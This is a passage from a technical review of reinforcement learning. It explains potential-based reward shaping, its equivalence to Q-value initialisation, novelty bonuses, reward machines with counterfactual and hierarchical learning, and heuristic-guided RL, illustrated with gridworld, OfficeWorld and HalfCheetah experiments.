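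Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still has. In the DoorKey example, an agent holding the key loses 0.003 on every step before the goal and 0.3 on the step into it. After discounting, these losses cancel the 0.297 it gained at the pick-up. An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward for the last step, but that only moves the problem back by one state, because the sum then ends in γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁).

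Time limits are a harder case. Grześ's rule also applies to a state where the episode ends only because time has run out, even though the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. Otherwise an agent could gain reward by holding the key when time runs out. Without discounting it would gain the full 0.3, but with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 250 steps it would gain only 0.024. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps and calculated that this changes the return by at most 4 per cent of the largest potential.

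The right choice depends on how the learning algorithm treats an episode cut off by the time limit. If it counts everything after the limit as worth zero, the leftover potential adds to the agent's total reward, and the designer has to cancel it. Some algorithms instead add their own estimate of the last state's value, as if the episode had continued. A correct estimate is lower by Φ with shaping than without it, so the leftover potential cancels without a special rule.

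If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends but is negative everywhere else, as it is when Φ is minus the distance to the goal, any step that ends the episode raises the potential, including a step into lava. In the lava task, with the straight-line distance scaled so that the potential is −1 at the start, an agent halfway to the goal earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The total shaping reward over the episode is the same for dying as for succeeding, so the best policy still avoids lava. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that 53 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

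### The ideal potential

Under the shaping theorem, a designer may choose any potential, but some help far more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating V*, the value of each state to an agent that acts optimally from there. If the potential Φ equals V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V* − V* = 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal action then has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has less.

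Suppose the agent is ten steps from a goal with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The value of its state is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.99⁸ − 0.99⁹ = 0 for a step towards the goal and 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99⁹, or about −0.018, for a step away. The agent can tell the two apart after trying each once. In Laud and DeJong's terms, shaping has shortened the reward horizon from ten steps to one.

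*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls using V* as the potential circular, because a designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent. It uses the agent's current estimate of the values instead. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar's review of earlier work, this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

A potential can be useful without being close to V*, though. In the ten-step lock, a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of right actions so far is a poor estimate of V*, which rises only from 0.914 to 1. But with this potential, each right action earns close to 0.1, and from the second position on, the agent loses its accumulated potential when it takes a wrong action. A Q-learning agent that starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random opens the lock after 38 steps on average, compared with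 2,046 without shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested rough estimates of this kind. On a grid where a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and each step costs 1 point, their potential was minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In a second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Here they used

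Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags the agent has collected and t is an estimate of the steps it would take to go directly to the goal. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 to −14 with the first flag and reaches −2 after the fourth. This is a subgoal reward in potential form. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. Other researchers compute the potential from demonstrations or from a reward machine.

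### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained where these gains come from when the agent keeps its Q-values in a table. Wiewiora proved that an agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) learns in exactly the same way as one that receives only the task's own reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

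The proof is by induction. Suppose that at some moment every entry in the second table, Q′, is higher than the matching entry in the first table, Q, by Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, the second learner corrects its entry in proportion to the error

r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Replacing Q′ with Q + Φ turns this into

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the error of the first learner, including its shaping reward. Both entries therefore move by the same amount, and the gap between them is still Φ(s). Since the gap is Φ(s) at the start, it stays Φ(s) for ever.

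The key example makes this concrete. Suppose the first table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent picks up the key and drops it again, which returns it to its original state:

| | Shaping: pick up | Shaping: drop | Starting values: pick up | Starting values: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| After picking up the key | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.3 |
| After dropping it | 0.149 | −0.076 | 0.149 | 0.224 |

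The two values for dropping the key always differ by 0.3, and the two for picking it up are always equal. Because the gap is the same for every action in a given state, it doesn't change which action has the highest value. Greedy and ε-greedy agents behave identically under the two methods, as do agents whose action probabilities are based on differences between Q-values. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms and advises designers who store Q-values in a table to set the starting values instead of adding a shaping reward.

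In tabular learning, potential-based shaping can therefore achieve no more than a good set of starting values would. A potential that depends only on whether the agent holds the key leaves all values at zero until the agent finds the key, so the search is as random as it would be without shaping. To help with that search, the potential has to vary among states where the agent lacks the key, for example with the agent's distance from it.

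Shaping also has the same weaknesses as starting values. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent whose values start too low may need exponentially many steps, relative to the size of the task, to find a goal, while optimistic values keep the number polynomial in deterministic environments. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), how fast an ε-greedy agent learns depends on how optimistic its starting values are compared with the potential. Müller and Kudenko express this dependence as inequalities on the scale and constant shift of Φ.

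In some algorithms, even an excellent potential has no effect. R-max learns a model of the environment and plans with it, assuming that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible value. Grześ showed that the potentials of well-known states cancel out during planning. Only the potentials of unfamiliar states can influence where the agent explores, and as long as they are not negative, R-max stays optimistic enough for its guarantees to hold.

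Neural networks complicate the equivalence because it is hard to set a network's starting values in every state. Wiewiora expected that shaping might still have an added benefit in continuous tasks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived a similar identity for PPO's critic, the network that estimates state values. If the critic's estimates are lower by exactly Φ, shaping has no effect on PPO's evaluation of actions. But the critic has to learn this difference from the agent's observations, and the potential may depend on the position of a goal that is out of view.

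Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit of shaping apart from its effect on exploration. Their task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car acted completely at random throughout training, so shaping could not guide its behaviour. In tests during the first fifth of training, the learned policies took 785 steps on average without shaping, 594 with a potential based on height and 379 with one based on progress to the right. The gain must therefore have come from passing information about value back more quickly.

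### Potentials for actions, changing potentials and novelty

Later work relaxed the requirement that a potential be a fixed function of the state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the main steps. One extension gives potentials to pairs of states and actions, so that a designer can recommend, say, toggling when the agent faces a locked door:

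F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Shaping now lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them, or it may choose the wrong action.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential to change during training. Suppose a state's potential is 0.3 when the agent enters it, and the designer's estimate rises to 0.5 before the agent leaves. The formula must still subtract the 0.3 it added on entry so that the sum telescopes as before. Shaping is then no longer equivalent to setting starting values, because a table filled in before training cannot contain potentials chosen later. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this extension to keep improving its potential function throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework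 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of changing rewards and finds that the relationship between how fast the reward changes and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

Novelty bonuses are the hardest case because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two current bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may therefore change the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues (2024) proposed PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation), which converts such bonuses to a potential-based form. The agent receives its novelty bonuses as usual, and on the last step of the episode PBIM subtracts their total, increased to offset discounting. On DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, PBIM kept agents from settling on a suboptimal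 policy and in some cases sped up training.

The increase becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a bonus of 0.01 on the first step has to lose 0.01/0.99ᴺ⁻¹ on step N. The loss is 0.12 when N is 250, but about 1.5 billion when N is 2,560, the step limit for the 16 × 16 DoorKey grid. Forbes and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and the agents trained with it never scored.

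They also tested two alternatives. One deducts each bonus after a fixed delay. Even with the best delay, a single step, its agents scored significantly lower than agents with the plain novelty bonus. The other gradually reduces the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. Its agents did well at first, but their scores dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues' new method, ADOPS, does not require the bonuses to cancel. It estimates each action's value with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better or a good one look worse. A version that phases in these corrections during training scored significantly higher than the plain novelty bonus, over 20 runs of each. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes correct value estimates, which a network does not produce early in training.

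### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee covers the policy an agent would reach if it learned the task perfectly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not cover how long this takes, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Shaping also does not make the task itself shorter. Parr argues that even a terrible potential does only limited damage, because the optimal policy has not changed. This defence is strong only if the training budget lasts until the agent finds that policy.

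Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments include a gain, a loss and several cases with no clear effect, all with the exact formula. They compared the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path around obstacles, and gave agents a view of either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. The table shows the average success rate over the whole of training, with ten runs per entry:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
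|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Walls, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Walls, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Unshaped agents in the lava task mostly failed because they could not find the gap. The shortest-path potential led them through it, while the straight-line potential leads towards the nearest barrier. In the wall task with the larger view, agents learned quickly without shaping, so it could improve little on that. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning by a modest but statistically clear amount. The shortest-path potential had a low average mainly because three of ten agents never learned, which is too few to rule out chance.

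Training that stops early can also leave an agent with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping. In the Mountain Car experiment, the potential for moving right was deliberately misleading, because the car first has to back away from the goal. It gave the better of the two early results above, but in the last 20 of the 100 training episodes its policies still took 290 steps, compared with 185 without shaping. In theory, training with and without this potential would eventually have converged on the same policy.

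Deep networks rarely reach the optimum that the theorem describes, and they may settle on a different policy. The three agents that never learned the wall task went in loops until time ran out. Without discounting, these episodes earned 2.5 to 2.8 points in total, compared with 2.1 for successful ones, because a negative potential gives a small reward for every step spent away from the goal. With discounting, reaching the goal was still clearly better. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that looping reduced the agent's reward, and two of ten agents still failed to learn.

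## The case for reward machines

Subgoal bonuses and shaping both change the rewards an agent receives. Supporters of reward machines instead propose letting the agent see the program that computes those rewards. The agent usually gets only the program's output, one number per step, and Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the rest. An agent that can inspect the program for the coffee task knows that the task has two stages and can work out what any step would have earned at either stage. It may then learn faster without any added reward.

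### The coffee machine, step by step

A reward machine is a way of writing the reward program so that its structure is visible. It consists of:

- a finite set of states U, one for each stage of the task, with a starting state u₀
- a set of terminal states F, which end the episode
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the events in the set σ have just occurred
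- a reward function δᵣ(u) for each machine state, which gives the reward for any step the agent takes while the machine is in that state

A labelling function L(s, a, s′), a separate piece of code, lists the events that occurred when action a took the environment from state s to state s′. In OfficeWorld, it returns {coffee} when the agent steps onto a coffee cell and an empty set when the agent steps onto an ordinary one.

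In a "simple" reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine state and the events. The coffee task needs no more than that:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | no change | 0 |

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace the coffee episode described earlier, without the bump into the wall:

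| Action | Cell reached | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | end | 1 |

If the agent had walked straight down from the start, the same last step into the office would have earned 0, and the machine would have stayed in u₀. The reward for a step therefore depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Such a reward is non-Markovian, and ordinary Q-learning cannot handle it when the agent sees only its coordinates.

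### Why ordinary methods work again

The machine condenses the whole history into one state, and that state is all the reward program needs. If the agent sees the pair (s, u) instead of s alone, the task becomes a standard Markov decision process with these transition probabilities:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

Adding the machine state doesn't change how the environment moves, and events determine how the machine state changes, so any algorithm that finds an optimal policy in a Markov decision process also finds one for the combined state. At cell (4, 6) with γ = 0.9, for example, the optimal Q-value for left is 0.73 both before and after the agent has coffee, but the value for down rises from 0.59 to 0.90. A table indexed by coordinates alone couldn't store both values for down because it would have only one entry for that action in each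 cell.

A finite machine can store only a limited amount of information. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this limit using regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A reward machine can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. This covers sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions such as "never step on a decoration", but not unlimited counting. A machine can reward an agent for delivering a third coffee by using a separate state for each number of coffees delivered so far, but no finite machine can reward it for delivering exactly as many coffees as letters if there is no upper limit on either.

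Several extensions relax these limits. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives the machine a memory that can grow, and its agents learned a counting task for every number tested. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses rewards with random noise, which an ordinary machine cannot represent because it always gives the same reward for the same transition.

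### Memory of the stage

An agent with a reward machine can outperform one without it because it remembers which stage of the task it has reached, learns from each step more than once, or divides the task into parts. Experiments often don't separate these effects.

An agent that uses a reward machine only to remember the stage of the task runs an ordinary algorithm on the pairs (s, u), which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the cross-product baseline. This memory may determine whether the agent can learn the task at all. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) found that Q-learning without memory and a DQN agent that saw the last 100 states both scored poorly on two OfficeWorld tasks, while an agent with a reward machine learned to solve both tasks optimally. However, the successful agent also reused its experience, so this comparison cannot show how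 much memory contributed.

Experiments by Parac and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of remembering the task's stage. Their agents used PPO and did not reuse steps for other machine states. Agents that received the machine's state as an input learned the coffee task reliably. Agents with a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, never learned it consistently, even when the event detectors were perfect. The agents with a machine also received a shaping reward, but agents trained without that reward reached a similar final return. Memory of the stage therefore seems to account for most of the difference between the machine and recurrent agents.

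Adding memory multiplies the size of the table by the number of machine states, and the baseline learns the part for each state separately. If an agent walks into the office a hundred times without coffee, those walks update only the entries for u₀, so they don't help it learn how to get there with coffee.

### Reusing every step

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM, removes this waste. The agent takes one real step from s to s′, then asks the machine what would have happened if it had been in any other state at the time. For every machine state u in U, it makes the update

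Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

where the reward is r = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), the next machine state is u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the maximum is over the actions a′. If u′ is terminal, the target is just r. Only one of these updates describes what really happened.

Suppose all Q-values start at zero, α = 0.5, and an agent without coffee wanders down from (4, 5) into the office. The step earns no reward in u₀, but it would have earned 1 and ended the episode in u₁, so CRM raises the value of moving down from (4, 5) in u₁ to 0.5. If the agent later wanders from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the value of that step in u₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. When the agent later picks up a coffee and returns to (4, 6), the moves that lead to the office already have the highest Q-values, whereas the baseline agent would have to find the office again.

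CRM can help with both exploration and credit assignment. The baseline gets its first reward only after it has found coffee and then the office within one episode. A CRM agent can find them in either order and in different episodes, which replaces one long search with two shorter ones. A bonus for picking up coffee has a similar purpose, but it can lead the agent to collect the bonus repeatedly or prefer the wrong coffee machine. CRM avoids both problems because it does not change what the agent is trying to maximise.

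Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that CRM with a Q-table converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair (s, u) infinitely often. The probability of moving from s to s′ does not depend on the machine state u, so an invented experience has the same distribution as a real one from the same pair, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies unchanged. The result assumes that the machine and the labelling function are correct.

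CRM needs a learning algorithm that can learn from other policies' experience, such as Q-learning or DQN. An earlier version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a test with moving coloured balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a network with 1,024 units per layer, while QRM used several networks with 64 units per layer.

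The same method works for other information that the reward machine stores. *About Time* (2025) studies reward machines with clocks, for tasks that have deadlines or minimum waiting times. Its agents also learned from each step as if the clocks had shown other possible readings. On two small test problems, Taxi and Frozen Lake, this reuse raised returns significantly and shortened episodes.

### Dividing the task

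Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) treats each transition in the machine as a separate subtask. For the coffee-and-mail task, one policy learns to get coffee first, another to get mail first, two more to get whichever item is still missing, and a fifth to go to the office. A high-level policy chooses among the policies available at the current stage. It can learn, for instance, to get the mail first when the mail is closer.

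In the gridworld experiments, each low-level policy received an extra reward of 1 for causing its target transition and 0 for causing a different one. This subgoal reward is used only within the subtask, and the high-level policy learns only from the task's reward. All the low-level policies learn from every step, so HRM reuses experience in the way that makes CRM effective. HRM also had extra knowledge, because the researchers left out the policies that would have learned to break decorations.

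The weakness of HRM is that each low-level policy learns to finish its own part as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the earlier example with coffee machines 2 and 5 steps away, the farther one is better for the whole task with γ = 0.9, at 0.48 against 0.31. But the policy for getting coffee receives a reward of 1 on reaching either machine. After discounting, that reward is 0.90 for the nearer machine and 0.66 for the farther one, so the policy learns to go to the nearer one. More training only reinforces this choice, and the high-level policy cannot correct it because it can choose "get coffee" but not which machine to use.

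How far HRM appears to fall short of the optimum depends on the measure. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task that takes 100 steps with the best policy and 104 with HRM's. HRM's policy scores 0.96 of the optimum on average reward per step, but only 0.66 on discounted return with γ = 0.9.

### Tests of reuse and division

In the main experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the baseline agents also had access to the reward machine's state, so any advantage of CRM or HRM must come from something other than memory.

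The researchers trained agents on four OfficeWorld tasks in rotation, with 60 runs per method. CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and was far ahead of the baseline. HRM learned even faster at first but settled on worse policies. They also trained new agents on the coffee-and-mail task alone, again with 60 runs. CRM was still ahead, but by less. With four tasks, CRM can use each step to update the stages of all four, so part of its lead in the first experiment came from sharing experience between tasks.

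The second test was a gridworld modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks. To make a bridge, for example, the agent has to get iron and wood, in either order, and then use a factory. The test used ten random maps, with six runs on each. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the gaps were much larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless there, because the tasks are more complex and the rewards sparser than in OfficeWorld.

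In the water world, the agent is a ball that has to touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. Q-values could not be stored in a table there, so the researchers used Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating them. Over ten maps with two runs each, CRM did best when one network had to learn all ten tasks, while HRM again learned faster at first but ended with lower performance. CRM also learned the best policies for a single hard task, which was to touch red, green and blue in that order without touching any other colour.

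The last two tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose six joints the agent moves by choosing forces. A small penalty for large forces makes the reward depend on more than the events, so these tasks need the general form of the machine. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. After training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6, averaged over 20 runs. CRM learned to slow down before each turning point, while HRM ran at full speed until it reached the point and overshot, the same fault that leads it to the wrong coffee. Without CRM or HRM, the underlying algorithm for continuous actions, DDPG, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

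The other task reversed the ranking. The robot had to pass B, C, D and E to reach a distant point F, and it earned a reward of 1,000 only at F. HRM learned to get there in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

### When reuse cannot help

The two HalfCheetah tasks show that CRM depends on the robot taking steps that would earn a reward in some machine state. In the lap task, the robot can reach one turning point while trying to reach the other, and CRM can use the machine to calculate what reward that would have earned at another stage. In the chain task, no step the robot takes before first reaching F would earn the reward of 1,000 in any machine state, so none of the several experiences CRM produces per step contains that reward. HRM does better in the chain task because it rewards its low-level policies for reaching B, C, D and E, and running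 towards the next point as fast as possible is close to the best way of reaching F.

Reuse therefore helps most when an agent can carry out later parts of a task before finishing the earlier ones. In OfficeWorld, for example, an agent can walk into the office without coffee. This is mostly impossible in DoorKey, because the agent cannot reach the goal until it unlocks the door, so no step before then would earn the final reward at any stage. After the agent unlocks the door, the invented experiences describe situations that never occur, such as standing in the second room at the stage "has not yet found the key". CRM should speed up learning much less on DoorKey than on OfficeWorld, even though both tasks divide into clear stages.

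Reuse also takes computing time, because the agent makes one update per machine state instead of one per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured the average time per run:

| Test | Memory only | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| OfficeWorld, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Minecraft-like maps, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Minecraft-like maps, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 | 62.4 |
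| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 | 37.1 |

On a single OfficeWorld task, CRM takes almost five times as long per step as the baseline. This cancels some of CRM's advantage in a simulated office, where steps take almost no time. Steps on a physical robot are much slower than computation, so the extra computation is usually worthwhile if it reduces the number of steps. CRM's updates can also run in parallel, which is why the overhead in the water world was small for one task.

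### What theory says about the gain

The convergence theorem for CRM does not show how many steps reuse saves. Regret bounds are more precise, but they apply to a different kind of algorithm. Regret is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. In 2023, Bourel and colleagues gave the first regret bounds designed for reward machines. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) extended them to machines whose transitions are random and unknown to the agent, as when a swiped card sometimes fails to open a door.

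The clearest result is by Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*. They consider episodes of H steps in an environment with O observable states and A actions, and assume that the agent knows the machine. After T steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in the regret of their algorithm is

√(H · O · A · T)

Lin and Zhang's bound does not include the number of machine states, |U|. A standard algorithm that treats every pair (s, u) as a separate state can guarantee no better than √(H · |U| · O · A · T), so it needs about |U| times as many steps to bring the average loss per step down to a given level. For the coffee-and-mail machine, which has four states before the end of the task, knowing the structure should save about three quarters of the steps. The bound matches a known lower limit, so no algorithm can improve on it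 by much in the worst case.

However, the bound's main term dominates only after very long training, when T is at least H³O³A². For OfficeWorld, with 108 cells, 4 actions and episodes of 100 steps, that is about 20 trillion steps. The theorem is good evidence that a long task need not become harder to learn merely because its machine has many states, but it cannot predict the learning curves in the experiments.

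The QR-Max algorithm in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* needs fewer observations because it learns separate models of the environment and the machine. Suppose an agent must try each action ten times in each state before relying on its model. In the coffee-and-mail task, treating every pair of cell and machine state as a separate state requires 108 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 17,280 observations. QR-Max needs 108 × 4 × 10 = 4,320 observations for the environment. Because the machine is deterministic, QR-Max needs only one observation for each of the 108 × 4 = 432 pairs to learn the machine, which brings the total to 4,752.

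QR-Max works without being given the machine's transitions in advance, as long as the agent can see which state the machine is in. In tests on five maps with seven machines each, it needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many samples as QRM and R-max. QRM also reuses every step, so reuse cannot explain the gap between it and QR-Max. Unlike QRM, QR-Max plans with its model and steers the agent toward actions it has not tried often enough.

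### Where the machines come from

The simplest way to get a reward machine is to write it by hand. The reward machine for the coffee task takes only a few lines, but the designer also has to write the labelling function. In OfficeWorld, this function looks up a cell in a list. A robot with a camera needs a program that recognises coffee, which makes mistakes.

Designers can also state the task in a formal language and translate it automatically into a reward machine. Linear temporal logic, for example, can express "eventually get coffee, after that eventually reach the office, and never step on a decoration". Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest using reward machines as a common format for several such languages, so that a learning method built for reward machines works for all of them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) extends this approach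 to a logic for measured quantities that change over time, with a labelling function that can use the whole episode so far. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language.

A third group of methods learns the machine from experience. Prob-IRM, a program by Parac and colleagues, records the events of each episode and whether it ended in success, failure or neither. It then searches for a short machine that correctly classifies as many of these records as possible. For example, the machine should classify "coffee, then office" as a success, but not "office" alone. When the current machine misclassifies too many episodes, Prob-IRM learns a new one and restarts policy training from scratch. On random OfficeWorld maps with perfect event detectors, its agents eventually did as well on the coffee task as agents with a handwritten machine, but they took longer. Prob-IRM can also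 work with unreliable detectors, a problem that Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed as unsolved.

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no labelling function because their transitions depend directly on the environment's state, through conditions such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". Their learning method starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts a different reward from the one the agent receives, the method stores that episode as a counterexample and uses a constraint solver to find the machine with the fewest states that fits all the counterexamples. On a discrete version of OfficeWorld, the agents learned optimal policies this way. With a suitable set of conditions to choose from, the learned machine had one state fewer than the original but gave the same rewards in every possible episode. In continuous environments, the policies were good but not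 optimal.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the machine's transitions and the labelling function from the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well, without observing any rewards or events. If the agent's probabilities of going left and down from cell (4, 6) differ between two histories, the machine must have been in a different state after each. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a solver. The paper proves that histories of up to |S| × |U|² steps contain all the constraints that matter, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a two-state machine on the 108 cells of OfficeWorld, that is 432 steps.

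Learning the machine from an agent's own rewards does not solve the exploration problem, however. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 predicts every reward correctly until the agent first succeeds. The agent therefore gets no information about the task's stages while it is searching for that first success, when it would need the information most. In one of the OfficeWorld tasks that Krug and Neider used, the agent received rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing successive stages, so the first counterexample to such a machine could come after the first stage. Shehab and colleagues avoid the problem only because another agent has already learned the task.

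## The case against relying on extra reward: the task stays as long

If the potential equals V*, the value of each state to an agent that acts optimally, an agent can find the best action by comparing immediate shaped rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, object that ordinary learning algorithms do not take this shortcut. Shaping changes the rewards but keeps the discount factor, so the algorithm still works on a task with the full horizon. Their argument has five steps:

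1. Learning takes longer when the horizon is longer. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the horizon or faster.
2. The discount factor sets the horizon the algorithm works with.
3. Potential-based shaping keeps the discount factor of the original task.
4. A good potential makes long-range planning unnecessary, but the algorithm goes on estimating long-term returns and exploring for better ones.
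5. Shaping therefore need not make learning faster, even with a perfect potential.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99 and V* as the potential, the shaped rewards for a step towards the goal and a step away differed by only 0.018. With the full discount factor, the agent adds 0.99 times an estimate of later rewards to each of these and compares the totals, so an error of 0.02 in one estimate can make the worse step rank higher. Errors also build up. If every update is off by the same amount, the final estimates can be off by 100 times that amount with γ = 0.99, but only twice that amount with a discount factor of 0.5.

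The fourth step does not hold for every algorithm. When values are stored in a table, shaping is equivalent to choosing their starting values, and with suitable starting values a Q-learning agent may hardly explore beyond the actions the potential favors. In the ten-step lock, shaping cut the search to a small fraction of its length without changing the discount factor.

The argument shows only that shaping does not necessarily speed up learning. An agent that fails to use the shortcut may still learn as fast as it would have without shaping, so experiments are needed to show that shaping slows learning.

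### Shortening the horizon

Cheng and colleagues propose a method called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, or HuRL. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V* and could equally serve as a potential. The agent then trains with a different reward and a lower discount factor:

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
discount factor: λγ

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, the two changes together give the target

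r + γ · [ (1 − λ) · h(s′) + λ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The agent thus estimates future reward by mixing the designer's heuristic with its own estimate. Suppose γ = 0.99, the step earns no reward, the heuristic value of the next state is 0.9 and the agent's own estimate is 0.7. The target is then 0.891 with λ = 0, 0.792 with λ = 0.5 and 0.693 with λ = 1. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies entirely on the heuristic, while at λ = 1 it faces the original task again.

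In each round of training, the agent acts in the original environment, the program rewrites the rewards of the recorded steps, and the learning algorithm trains on those steps with the lower discount factor. The designer raises λ towards 1 over the rounds, so the heuristic guides the agent early on but cannot mislead it permanently.

HuRL differs from ordinary potential-based shaping mainly in its lower discount factor, λγ. Cheng and colleagues show that, under this discount factor, the ordinary shaping reward equals HuRL's reward plus a further potential-based term. The two rewards therefore lead to the same best action in every state when both are used with λγ. HuRL's form has the advantage of keeping returns in the same range as in the original task, provided the heuristic lies in that range too.

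The learning algorithm must also find good actions in every state the agent visits. With λ = 0, the return from the starting state depends only on the first action, so an algorithm that maximised only this return would learn nothing about the second action. Q-learning avoids this by learning a separate value for each state-action pair.

### A chain of ten states

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with ten states in a row. The agent starts in state 3, moves left or right, and stays in state 1 or state 10 once it reaches either. Moving left from state 2 gives a reward of 0.1. Moving right from state 4 gives a reward of −0.2, but the agent can then earn 0.1 by moving right from state 5. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move right from state 3.

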